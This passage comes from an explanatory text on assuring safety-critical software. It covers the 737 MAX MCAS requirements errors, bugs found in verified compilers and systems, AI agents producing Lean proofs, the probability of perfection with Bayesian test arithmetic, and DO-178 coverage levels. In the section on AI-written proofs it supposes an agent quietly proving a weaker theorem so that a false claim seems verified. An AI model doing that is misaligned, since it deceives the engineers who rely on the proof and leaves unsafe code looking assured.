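The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) counts the specification, verifier, compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware as part of it.

For the capped addition, the trusted base also includes the assumption that nothing changes the readings between the capping and the addition. Suppose the radar's driver software interrupts the program at that point and overwrites the capped reading with a new one of 20,000. The sum can then reach 36,000 and overflow, although all three lines of the proof are correct for the code they describe.

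Rushby lists the hazards that can undermine such a guarantee, starting with the requirements.

### Wrong requirements: the Boeing 737 MAX

Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case, because official investigations make it possible to separate errors in Boeing's requirements for the software from errors in their implementation.

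The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing countered this with a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the design. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS acted when one angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

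On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Automatic nose-down commands came more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the sensors differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

The FAA (2020) listed the faults that Boeing had to correct before the aircraft could fly again. Four of them concern what the software did:

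| What the software did | Kind of error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS acted on a single sensor | Requirements and design | MCAS uses both sensors |
| MCAS repeated its command after each correction by the pilots | Requirements and design | One activation for each high-angle event |
| Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position | Requirements and design | A limit leaves the pilots enough control |
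| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator | Implementation | The alert works on every aircraft |

The three MCAS faults follow from the control law as Boeing designed it. A proof that the code implemented this law would probably have succeeded, and both aircraft would still have crashed. An international panel of aviation authorities reached a similar conclusion in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019), which cites MCAS as evidence of the risk of "requirements determination and design errors". The panel found that the safety analyses fell behind as MCAS changed from a relatively mild function to a much more aggressive one, and that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a whole.

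The mistakes began with assumptions about how pilots would respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and counter it. Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator, but the simulator reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the false sensor reading that caused it. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the accident crews faced.

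The missing alert is a different kind of error. Boeing meant the alert to be standard on every aircraft and to appear whenever the sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. FlightGlobal quotes Indonesian investigators as finding that the display software "did not correctly implement" it. Trying to prove that the software met this requirement would have exposed the error, but the alert only informed the pilots and had no part in pushing the nose down.

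Formal tools can help with requirements if somebody thinks to check the right property. An engineer could have asked a model checker to prove that no single false sensor reading can move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The tool would have returned a counterexample in which the reading stays high and the stabiliser moves further after every correction. But an engineer who thought to write down that property would already have doubted the use of a single sensor. Rushby leaves wrong requirements outside formal verification altogether, on the grounds that they invalidate the safety case for the whole system.

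### Wrong formalisation

An engineer may make a mistake when translating a correct English requirement into logic. Suppose the brake's specification says that the program must brake when d < 4v, with d in metres and v in metres per second, but the engineer who formalises it takes d in centimetres. At 20 metres per second, the formal condition then holds only within 80 centimetres of the pedestrian, instead of 80 metres. If the programmer made the same mistake, the tool will prove that the program satisfies the formal requirement.

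Rushby considers this the main hazard within formal verification. In his view, a specification that nobody has analysed with a tool is no more likely to be right than a program that nobody has run. Researchers who mechanically analysed a number of specifications in the Z notation, including some from industry, found flaws in most of them. He recommends challenging a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it. For example, the specification above should imply that "a pedestrian 50 metres ahead at 20 metres per second triggers the brake". The proof would fail, revealing the mistake with the units.

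A specification can also contradict itself. If one assumption limits the readings to 16,000 and another requires some reading to equal 20,000, every statement can be proved from them, including both "the sum never overflows" and "the sum always overflows". Engineers can prevent this by building specifications only from definitions that the tool has checked. Where they need assumptions, they can give an example that satisfies all of them at once.

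Some errors in a specification are harmless, since a proof may never use the faulty part. Rushby reports that others have found flaws in his own specifications, but none that invalidated a theorem.

### Gaps between the verified model and the running program

Engineers often verify an algorithm or a state machine, and someone then writes the C code by hand. Rushby considers this gap between the verified design and the code the most serious one in most projects. Other gaps arise when two tools use the same notation with different meanings, or when the model uses an exact square root but the processor computes a rounded one.

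Research teams have closed many of these gaps by verifying whole stacks of software and hardware, but when Rushby wrote in 2009, most projects had to trust their compilers and processors because these had long been widely used. He recommends testing the finished program on the real hardware, with test cases that a tool generates from the most detailed formal specification. Any failure at this stage contradicts something the team believed it had proved, so these tests have a different purpose from ordinary debugging.

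### An unsound tool

Outsiders tend to worry most about errors in the prover, which is often far more complicated than the program it checks. Many provers therefore check every proof with a small kernel that applies only a few basic rules of logic. The rest of the prover can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel will reject an invalid one. HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of code, and a stronger version of HOL Light has proved it sound. The stronger version was needed because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sound prover of this kind cannot prove its own soundness. Other provers write a log of each proof, which a separate, simpler program checks.

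Rushby considers unsound tools a much smaller concern than wrong or incomplete formalisation. He wrote that all the major provers had contained errors, but that he knew of no false theorem that had later been used elsewhere. Fonseca and colleagues found that the scripts and frameworks around a prover have a worse record.

### The record of verified software

Compilers allow an unusually direct comparison, because testers can give the same programs to verified and unverified ones. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) did this with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result under the rules of the language. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the binaries and compared the outputs, so that any disagreement exposed a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams.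 Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another, and several of these compilers were in routine use for safety-critical embedded systems. Even with optimisation turned off, a common precaution, GCC and LLVM still had 23 such bugs between them.

CompCert was among the 11. The proof did not cover its front end, where Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made the compiler produce wrong code. Two other bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the limit on a 16-bit field, so CompCert generated an instruction with −44,432 in that field, which is outside its range. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction, so this mistake did no harm.

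The middle stages of a compiler rearrange and optimise the program. The researchers found bugs in these stages in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert, where the proof covers them. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) notes that intensive random testing had still found no bugs in the verified parts. The 2011 result is limited because Csmith did not then generate programs with floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

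Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data. They reviewed the code, wrote test cases and disturbed the network and the file system. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server, for example, assumed that a single read from the network always returns a complete request, and crashed when it received part of one.
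- Two were in specifications.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right and mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The faults were in the specification and at the edges of the verified code, often in components of only a few hundred lines. The three systems are research prototypes, but the pattern matches CompCert's. In embedded software, the drivers that read sensors and command actuators are in the same position as the shim layer.

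Formal proof has been used for longer in rail and aviation, but the accounts are less detailed. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that proof entirely replaced unit testing for the software of Paris Metro Line 14, and that the software's developers have reported no faults since the line opened in October 1998. It also says that engineers showed the flight-control software of the Airbus A340 and A380 to be free of arithmetic and memory faults. Several of the paper's co-authors work for a company that sells verification, and the metro record comes from the software's own developers.

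Even a perfect operating record would support only a modest claim about the metro's software, so any stronger confidence has to come from the proof. If the line has run 20 hours a day for 28 years with unchanged software and no failures, it has run for about 204,000 hours, and the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour at 99% confidence. Counting 50 trains as separate copies lowers the bound to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, still hundreds of times higher than aviation's 10⁻⁹.

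### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, this kind of evidence took too much expert work for most projects. Expert teams spent years on landmark systems such as CompCert, and a change in the requirements meant redoing much of the proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, five long-running AI agents directed by one person had produced over 320,000 lines of definitions and proofs in 37 days. Hickey worked mostly in evenings and at weekends, using consumer AI subscriptions. The proofs were written in Lean, a programming language whose kernel checks every proof, and no human reviewed them.

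Most of that material is number theory. The part closest to embedded software took seven days and consists of a verified compiler for a small instruction set (about 5,000 lines of Lean), a multitasking executive with its applications (11,000 lines), and a processor design that Hickey submitted for manufacture.

The hardware is only partly verified. In the first version submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from designs that the Lean kernel had checked, and agents wrote the rest directly in a hardware language. Equivalence checkers outside the kernel cover some of the steps from design to circuit. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chip in May 2027.

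The campaign also still required a lot of human work. Hickey measured roughly its last five days, in which the agents added 57,000 lines of Lean, and found that he had been engaged for about 37 hours, or nearly eight hours a day. He is a specialist in formal methods, so other engineers might need longer. At one point he estimated how much verification added to the cost of the work and ruled out a factor of 10 to 100. He withdrew the estimate the same day because a second run changed it by a factor of 52. One of three runs fell in the range he had ruled out. The campaign therefore shows that one expert can now produce verified software faster than was previously possible, but not how much cheaper a verified brake controller would be.

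Hickey spent his own time on designs and on the statements of theorems, because the kernel can check that a proof is valid but not whether the theorem is the one somebody needed. Before any code exists, he writes the objective in ordinary prose, has agents search it for gaps and inconsistencies, and fixes the criteria for success. Afterwards, the agents restate each result in simpler terms, and the kernel checks that the original theorem implies the restatement, which may therefore be weaker than the theorem but never stronger. These checks and the kernel caught about 255 errors during two weeks of the campaign, including claims with the wrong scope and mistakes in the statements of theorems, and no incorrect proof entered the record.

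Reading the theorem statement matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose someone asks an agent to prove that the uncapped addition of two radar readings never overflows. The claim is false, so it has no proof, but the agent can easily prove that the sum fits if both readings are at most 16,000. The kernel will accept that proof because the weaker statement is true. Hickey's rules forbid agents to weaken a statement to get a proof accepted, and require every unproved assumption to appear in the theorem itself. An engineer still has to read the assumption and know that the radars report values up to 20,000.

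## Probability of perfection: putting proof and testing on one scale

A proof shows that a program has a property, while a safety target limits how often the program may fail, so an assessor cannot compare the two directly. Rushby connects them through Littlewood's idea of a probability of perfection. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) had already compared estimates of failure rate with evidence of perfection in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*.

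### What perfection means

Software is perfect if it never fails in its intended use, however long that use lasts. Correctness only means that a program meets its written requirements. If Boeing's programmers implemented MCAS exactly as designed, the software was correct but not perfect. A program that rounds an average up where its requirements say to round down is incorrect, but it is still perfect if the difference never causes a failure.

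Perfection also differs from reliability, which is a matter of degree. A program with a pfd of 10⁻⁸ is extremely reliable but imperfect, because a perfect program has a pfd of exactly zero. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) counts only faults that would violate a safety requirement, so a misspelt message on a maintenance screen does not make a program imperfect.

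A claim of perfection does not depend on the operational profile. The shutdown program with the stuck-thermometer fault had a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³, depending on how often the combination of readings that made it fail occurred. A perfect program has a pfd of zero in either case, so the claim holds for any plant with the same possible demands and required responses, even if the demands occur with different frequencies.

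The assurance from a probability of perfection also does not weaken with time. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 independent demands in its life. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, an assessor needs a pfd of about 10⁻⁵ or a 90% probability of perfection. If the system stays in service for 100,000 demands, the pfd of 10⁻⁵ gives only a 37% chance of no failure, while the probability of perfection still gives at least a 90% chance.

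The same arithmetic applies to aircraft. A catastrophic condition with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 1% chance of ever occurring in a fleet that flies 10⁷ hours. Software with a 99% probability of perfection also has at most a 1% chance of ever causing it, and that limit stays at 1% if the fleet flies a hundred times as many hours. Passengers would not be satisfied if the software, when faulty, crashed every hundredth flight, so Strigini and Povyakalo also want evidence that it would rarely fail if it did contain faults.

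### Uncertainty in the world and about the world

A probability of perfection sounds odd because a program is either perfect or not. Rushby explains it by distinguishing uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, because there is uncertainty in the world. Not knowing whether the coin is fair is uncertainty about the world, and tossing the coin many times reduces it. For software, the pfd expresses uncertainty in the world, because nobody knows which demand will come next. An assessor's uncertainty about the value of the pfd is uncertainty about the world.

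*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to show how perfection can have a probability in the world as well. The urn holds every program that comparable teams might have written for the same task with the same methods. Developing a program is like drawing one at random, and the probability of imperfection (pnp) is the chance of drawing an imperfect one. Nobody can look inside the urn, so an assessor must form beliefs about pnp from evidence such as proofs, reviews and the record of similar products.

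### Rushby's bound and his budget

The link to failure takes one line. On a randomly chosen demand,

P(failure) = P(failure | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

A perfect program never fails, so the first product is zero. An imperfect program fails with a probability of at most 1, so

P(failure) ≤ pnp.

The bound treats a program with one fault that shows up once in 10⁸ demands as if it failed on every demand. Rushby accepts this pessimism because it leaves only pnp to estimate. An assessor who also estimated how often an imperfect program fails would probably rely on some of the same considerations for both numbers, and would then need a joint distribution for them.

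Rushby then proposes a budget for a formally verified component, which he imagines working beside a second, unverified channel. His target for pnp is 10⁻⁴. He thinks a careful assessor could assign about 10⁻⁴ to wrong formalisation, a similar figure to gaps in the formal analysis, and 10⁻⁵ or less to an unsound tool. Even if these hazards overlap, the probability that at least one of them has occurred cannot exceed the sum:

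10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴.

This is about twice the target. The discrepancy is not serious because Rushby works in orders of magnitude, but an assessor who had to meet 10⁻⁴ exactly could allow only about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for each of the two larger hazards.

The figures are Rushby's judgements. He says he can suggest only the relative weight of the hazards, and he offers the numbers to make his proposal concrete. He leaves wrong requirements out of the budget, although his definition of perfection includes having the right requirements. The sum therefore bounds only the chance that the program is incorrect, and an assessor has to add a fourth term for the requirements.

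Experience with verified software gives some reason to doubt Rushby's figure for gaps. In both the CompCert compiler and verified distributed systems, testers found faults just outside what the proofs covered. These faults show where the figure is most likely to be too low, but they do not refute it, because those programs are much larger than the simple safety monitors Rushby had in mind.

### Adding failure-free tests

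Rushby's bound does not use test results. Bayes' theorem can combine them with a prior belief in perfection, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every range of pfd values. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that an assessor who picks a distribution for convenience adds assumptions that no evidence supports. When the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

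In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³". Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

Suppose the assessor's only prior belief is a probability θ that the program is perfect, and the claim is that its pfd is at most p. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could lie on any pfd above zero. In the worst case, all of it lies just above p, because of all the pfds that make the claim false, those give the program the best chance of passing the tests. A program with a pfd far above p would probably fail during testing.

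A perfect program passes n tests with certainty, and the worst-case imperfect one passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, if the tests are independent. After n failure-free tests, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence that pfd ≤ p = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

With θ = 0.9, p = 10⁻⁴ and a required confidence of 99%, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.9 / (99 × 0.1) = 1/11, so n ≈ ln 11 / 10⁻⁴, or about 24,000 tests. The zero-failure formula, which uses no prior, requires about 46,000 for 99% confidence. The two 99% figures mean different things, because only the Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this program.

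| Prior probability of perfection, θ | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence that pfd ≤ 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 115,000 |
| 0.1 | 67,900 |
| 0.5 | 45,900 |
| 0.9 | 24,000 |
| 0.95 | 16,500 |
| 0.98 | 7,000 |
| 0.99 | 0 |

An assessor who thinks perfection is as likely as not needs almost exactly as many tests as the zero-failure formula gives, and a more sceptical assessor needs more. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the road testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount. The table shows that the number of tests falls substantially only when the prior confidence is already close to the confidence required.

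### The price of assuming the worst

A prior that looks pessimistic before testing can give optimistic predictions afterwards. Rushby's assumption that an imperfect program fails on every demand is the safest one before testing, but after a single successful test it would imply that the program is perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo make the same point about an assessor who considers every non-zero pfd equally likely. If this assessor starts with θ = 0.5 and sees 1,000 demands without failure, the calculated probability of another 1,000 without failure is 99.95%, compared with 83% under the worst prior consistent with θ = 0.5.

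The worst prior also depends on the claim. For "pfd ≤ p" it puts the imperfect programs just above p, but for "no failure in the next 1,000 demands" it puts them at a different value. An assessor therefore has to repeat the calculation for each claim, and cannot derive the conservative figure for one from the figure for another.

Salako and Muhammad show how much more testing this caution can require. Their earlier example, which treated every pfd as equally plausible before testing, required 4,602 failure-free demands. They repeat the calculation for an assessor who keeps only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges: up to 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. This assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands to support the same claim. About nine-tenths of these demands are needed because the assessor no longer assumes how probability is distributed within each range.

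Despite this drawback, the method can explain how regulators might reasonably approve an aircraft with little evidence from flights. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that an aircraft type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in its life but only about 1,000 before certification. They argue that the approval needs to cover only about the first six months, when the fleet is small. With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 failure-free test flights, the worst-case chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure is 97%, and for the next 10,000 it is 93%. Each failure-free period then supports a claim about a longer one, and the chance never falls below 90%.

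### Doubt about independent tests

These calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system with a target pfd of 10⁻⁴ and three assessors, all of whom assign zero probability to the system being perfect. Each assessor allows a 5% chance that the test results are positively correlated, so that successes come in clusters, and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the system meets the target rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

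The fall occurs because a longer clean record makes it more likely that something is wrong with the tests. For example, the generator may be producing only easy demands, or the oracle may be missing failures. If the results are perfectly correlated, a program that passes one test passes them all, so a program with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. Independent tests would almost certainly expose such a program within a million demands. Suspecting negative correlation makes no visible difference, because negatively correlated tests would be even less likely than independent ones to produce a long clean record.

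A possibility of perfection prevents the fall. In a sequel, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, assess a reactor protection system that the assessor believes has a 70% chance of containing no faults. Confidence in the 10⁻⁴ target now rises throughout, but it levels off at

θ / (θ + (1 − p)φ),

where φ is the prior probability of positive correlation. If φ is 5%, the limit is 93%, and no amount of testing takes the assessor any further. To reach 99%, φ has to be below about 0.7%. In the example with θ = 0.9 and 24,000 tests, a doubt of just 1% about independence would put 99% permanently out of reach.

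More tests of the same kind do not help at that point, because either a perfect program or a defective test set-up could explain the clean record. The assessor needs other evidence, for instance from planting known faults in a copy of the program and checking that the tests detect them.

### Where θ comes from

The figures 0.9 and 0.7 could be dismissed as made up, but Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support them. An organisation can point to a series of similar products, developed in the same way, that have turned out to be free of faults. Or it can estimate how many faults its programs contain before verification and what share of them verification catches. If programs of a certain kind contain two faults on average and verification removes 99% of them, an average of 0.02 faults per program remain, so at least 98% of the programs should be free of faults.

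Both arguments rely on records that few organisations keep. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues estimate θ at roughly 22% from the Knight and Leveson experiment, in which 6 of the 27 versions of a program never failed, but they stress that the figure is only an illustration.

The zero-failure formula can be applied to products instead of demands to calculate how long a track record must be. At 99% confidence, an organisation needs 44 comparable products, all of them perfect, to support θ = 0.9. It needs 459 to support θ = 0.99 and 46,050 to support Rushby's pnp of 10⁻⁴. A large supplier might conceivably have 44 similar verified products, but no organisation is likely to have 46,050. Data could therefore one day support a claim that combines a moderate θ with tests, but a pnp of 10⁻⁴ will still rest on expert opinion.

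The next objection is that no expert has had the feedback needed to tell a pnp of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻³. According to Strigini and Povyakalo, people judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products and rarely learns the true pfd of the good ones. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed first asking certifiers simpler questions, such as how many of 100 systems that had met a given set of aviation objectives would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. The answers might distinguish 90% from 99%, but hardly 99.9% from 99.99%.

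A reviewer of the 2017 paper doubted that assessors facing legal consequences would be any more willing to state a few points of a distribution than the whole of it. Zhao and colleagues reply that the task is still difficult but much smaller, and that an assessor can choose cautious values. They call refusing to speculate the "safe and honest option" for an assessor who cannot justify even those. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the method cannot be used where the evidence for θ is missing. Salako and Muhammad list the best way to obtain such partial beliefs as an open question.

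A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. If θ was the only prior belief, worst-case confidence in the pfd bound also falls to zero, since nothing rules out a pfd above p. Critics may also find the argument fragile for this reason, but Strigini and Povyakalo consider it an advantage. When a product reputed to be free of design faults fails, engineers normally withdraw it until they have found the cause, and the old argument no longer applies.

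### Quasi-perfection

Even an excellent track record cannot prove that past products were perfect, because a product that has never failed may just have a tiny pfd. Successful tests leave the same doubt. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) modelled how failure-free operation changes the probability of perfection. They later reported that, in the worst case, even an infinite number of successful tests does not raise this probability.

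Their 2017 paper therefore introduces quasi-perfection. A program is quasi-perfect if its pfd is below a threshold ε so small that nobody would notice the difference from perfection during the life of the system. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years, or 100 in all. For a 99% chance of no failure in those demands, ε has to be about 10⁻⁴.

One of their illustrative examples starts with a 90% probability of perfection. The upper bound on the probability of imperfection is 2.8% after 100,000 failure-free tests and still 2.8% after 10 million. Over the same range, with ε = 10⁻⁶, the upper bound on the probability that the program is not quasi-perfect falls from 2.5% to about one in a million.

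An assessor can also use quasi-perfection in the confidence formula. If θ is now the prior probability that the pfd is at most ε, the worst case puts these good programs at exactly ε, and the result is

confidence that pfd ≤ p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

For θ = 0.9, p = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁵, 99% confidence takes about 26,600 tests, compared with 24,000 for true perfection. The formula works only if p is greater than ε. No amount of testing can support a stricter claim than ε, because the stated belief allows every good program to have a pfd of exactly ε.

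Doubt about whether tests are independent weakens a reliability claim much more if the program can only be quasi-perfect than if it may be perfect. Salako and Zhao calculate 99% bounds on the pfd after 100,000 failure-free tests. If the tests are independent, the bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a program that may be perfect and 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ for one whose pfd can at best be ε = 10⁻⁵. If the assessor believes there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound for the second program rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. For the first program, with θ = 0.7, the same doubt raises the bound only to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵.

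### Can a learned module be perfect?

A perception network is almost certainly not perfect. Salako and Zhao write that the software of self-driving cars "cannot be expected to be fault-free", because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. SMIRK's requirements allow its recognition component to miss some pedestrians. The brake as a whole can tolerate a single miss, but nobody has a proof, or a series of flawless earlier products, to suggest that such a brake never fails. This objection applies more to perception than to machine learning in general. A small network that replaces a known formula has a precise specification and could in principle be perfect.

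When θ = 0, the worst-case confidence is zero however many tests the module passes, but when θ = 0.001 it reaches 99% after 115,000 independent tests. An assessor cannot tell a belief of zero from a belief of one in a thousand, so a conclusion that depends on the difference deserves little trust.

Quasi-perfection does not require that a network never err, but its threshold is very strict for a product that sells in large numbers. Suppose a million cars each drive 5,000 hours and meet one pedestrian on a collision course per 10,000 hours. The fleet then faces 500,000 demands, and a 99% chance of no failure requires an ε of 2 × 10⁻⁸. No current evidence about a perception network would justify much belief in such a figure.

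The assessor can choose a looser threshold and no longer require a failure-free lifetime. Zhao and colleagues (2020) do this for self-driving cars, with θ as the prior confidence that the car meets an engineering goal, such as being a hundred times safer than human drivers. They also set a lower limit on the failure rate, since a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. More recently, Salako and Muhammad used prior confidence that a classifier monitoring a self-driving car meets an engineering goal.

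For the emergency brake, an assessor might believe there is an even chance that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ and want 99% confidence that it is at most 10⁻³. This takes about 5,100 failure-free encounters, slightly more than the 4,603 that the zero-failure formula requires without any prior. A moderate belief in a learned module therefore saves no testing. Real perception systems also fail occasionally during long trials, which rules out perfection. Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can help an assessor who doubts independence, because they rule out perfect correlation and so allow confidence to approach certainty, though only after far more tests.

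Zhao and colleagues see better prospects for the simple safety subsystems around the learned software, such as one that stops the car safely. Developers may be able to build these without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods, which would give an assessor grounds for a θ well above zero.

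## Coverage and assurance levels: the evidence that standards accept

Engineers who build a safety subsystem by conventional methods usually follow a certification standard, which sets out the evidence a regulator will accept. For software, that evidence is rarely a probability, because, as Rushby notes, random testing cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation's 10⁻⁹. Standards instead prescribe activities that an inspector can check, such as testing each requirement and having a second engineer review the design. These activities aim to make software correct, but do not establish how often it will fail.

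### The DO-178 levels

The current guidelines for airborne software, DO-178C, replaced the 1992 version, DO-178B, in 2011. Engineers first assess how a software malfunction could affect the aircraft, and the worst possible effect determines the software's assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Associated limit per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Structural coverage required |
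|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | 26 | None |
| E | None | – | 0 | 0 | None |

The limits come from the rules for whole aircraft systems, not from DO-178, and Rushby interpolated the limit for Level B. An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The higher levels also require more independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the result. DO-178C requires this independence for 2 objectives at Level D and 30 at Level A.

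### Modified condition/decision coverage

Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal elements that a set of tests exercises. Under DO-178, testers derive their tests from the requirements, run them, and then look for code that the tests missed. Missed code means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program does something nobody asked for. The main use of structural coverage is to find such unintended functions.

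Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement. Decision coverage requires every decision, such as the one in an if-statement, to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires two tests for each condition within a decision, to show that changing only that condition can change the outcome.

Suppose the control program of an emergency brake applies the brakes when

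A and (B or C),

where A means that the network reports a pedestrian, B that the time to collision is below four seconds, and C that the distance is below five metres. Tests 1 and 2 below achieve decision coverage, and all four together achieve MC/DC.

| Test | A | B | C | Brake? | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes | – |
| 2 | false | true | false | no | With test 1, shows the effect of A |
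| 3 | true | false | false | no | With test 1, shows the effect of B |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes | With test 3, shows the effect of C |

A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, while testing every combination would take 1,024. The tests beyond decision coverage can catch errors that it misses. If the programmer wrote "not C" by mistake, tests 1 and 2 still pass, but tests 3 and 4 fail.

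Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss a serious fault. Suppose the programmer wrote "exactly one of B and C" where the requirement says "B or C". All four tests pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But the program never brakes when B and C are both true, as they are whenever a pedestrian is less than five metres ahead of a car moving faster than 4.5 km/h.

The coverage figure also does not measure how often each combination occurs. Even if the four tests had been a random sample of real demands, four successes would show with 99% confidence only that the pfd is at most 68%.

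### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to submit proofs instead of some tests. For the braking decision, a tool can compare the code with the requirement for all eight combinations and return the one where they differ.

The developer has to justify that the analysis method is sound and that its assumptions hold. If the proof is about source code, the developer also has to show that the result holds for the compiled program. Some tests on the real computer are still required, because a proof about code does not show that the code and the hardware work together.

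A proof does not run the program, so structural coverage cannot measure how thorough the proof is. DO-333 instead requires four checks to find the same gaps: that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that data flows only where intended, and that the program contains no code without a purpose. Tools can automate much of the last two checks. Engineers have to judge whether the requirements are complete, because that depends on what people wanted from the software.

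### What the extra objectives are worth

Rushby asks how the extra objectives at each level would produce the lower failure rate associated with it. In DO-178B, Level B has eight more objectives than Level C, and the limit on the failure rate drops from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. If the eight objectives contributed equally, each would have to reduce the failure rate by a factor of about 1.8. Level A adds a single objective, MC/DC, which would have to reduce the rate by another factor of 100 by itself. Rushby finds this last step particularly problematic because MC/DC testing is completely different from the random testing that can measure a failure rate.

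A defender of the standards can reply, without contradiction, that they contain no such claim and that a level only matches the amount of care to the possible harm. But then nothing connects the software's level to the numerical target for the whole aircraft.

The usual defence of DO-178 is its service record. Airliners have depended on software developed to this standard for decades, and investigators have rarely, if ever, blamed a crash on code that departed from its requirements. This is good evidence that the process produces code that meets its requirements, and it fits Rushby's view that most failures come from wrong requirements.

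Service history is much weaker evidence for any particular failure rate. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, accumulates 3 × 10⁸ hours. If one program ran unchanged on all of them without a failure, the zero-failure formula would give a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 99% confidence, which is 15 times the target. Adding the hours of other aircraft types does not help much, because they run different programs. Those programs provide evidence about the development process, but the sample size is then the number of programs, which is far smaller than the number of flight hours.

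The record also cannot show which activities are responsible for it. Level A software tends to come from experienced companies and run on redundant computers, and regulators examine it closely. No airline flies matched sets of aircraft with and without MC/DC-tested software, which would help isolate the effect of that testing. The record covers programs that people wrote from requirements, so it does not carry over to a neural network.

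### Why one image can cover all the code

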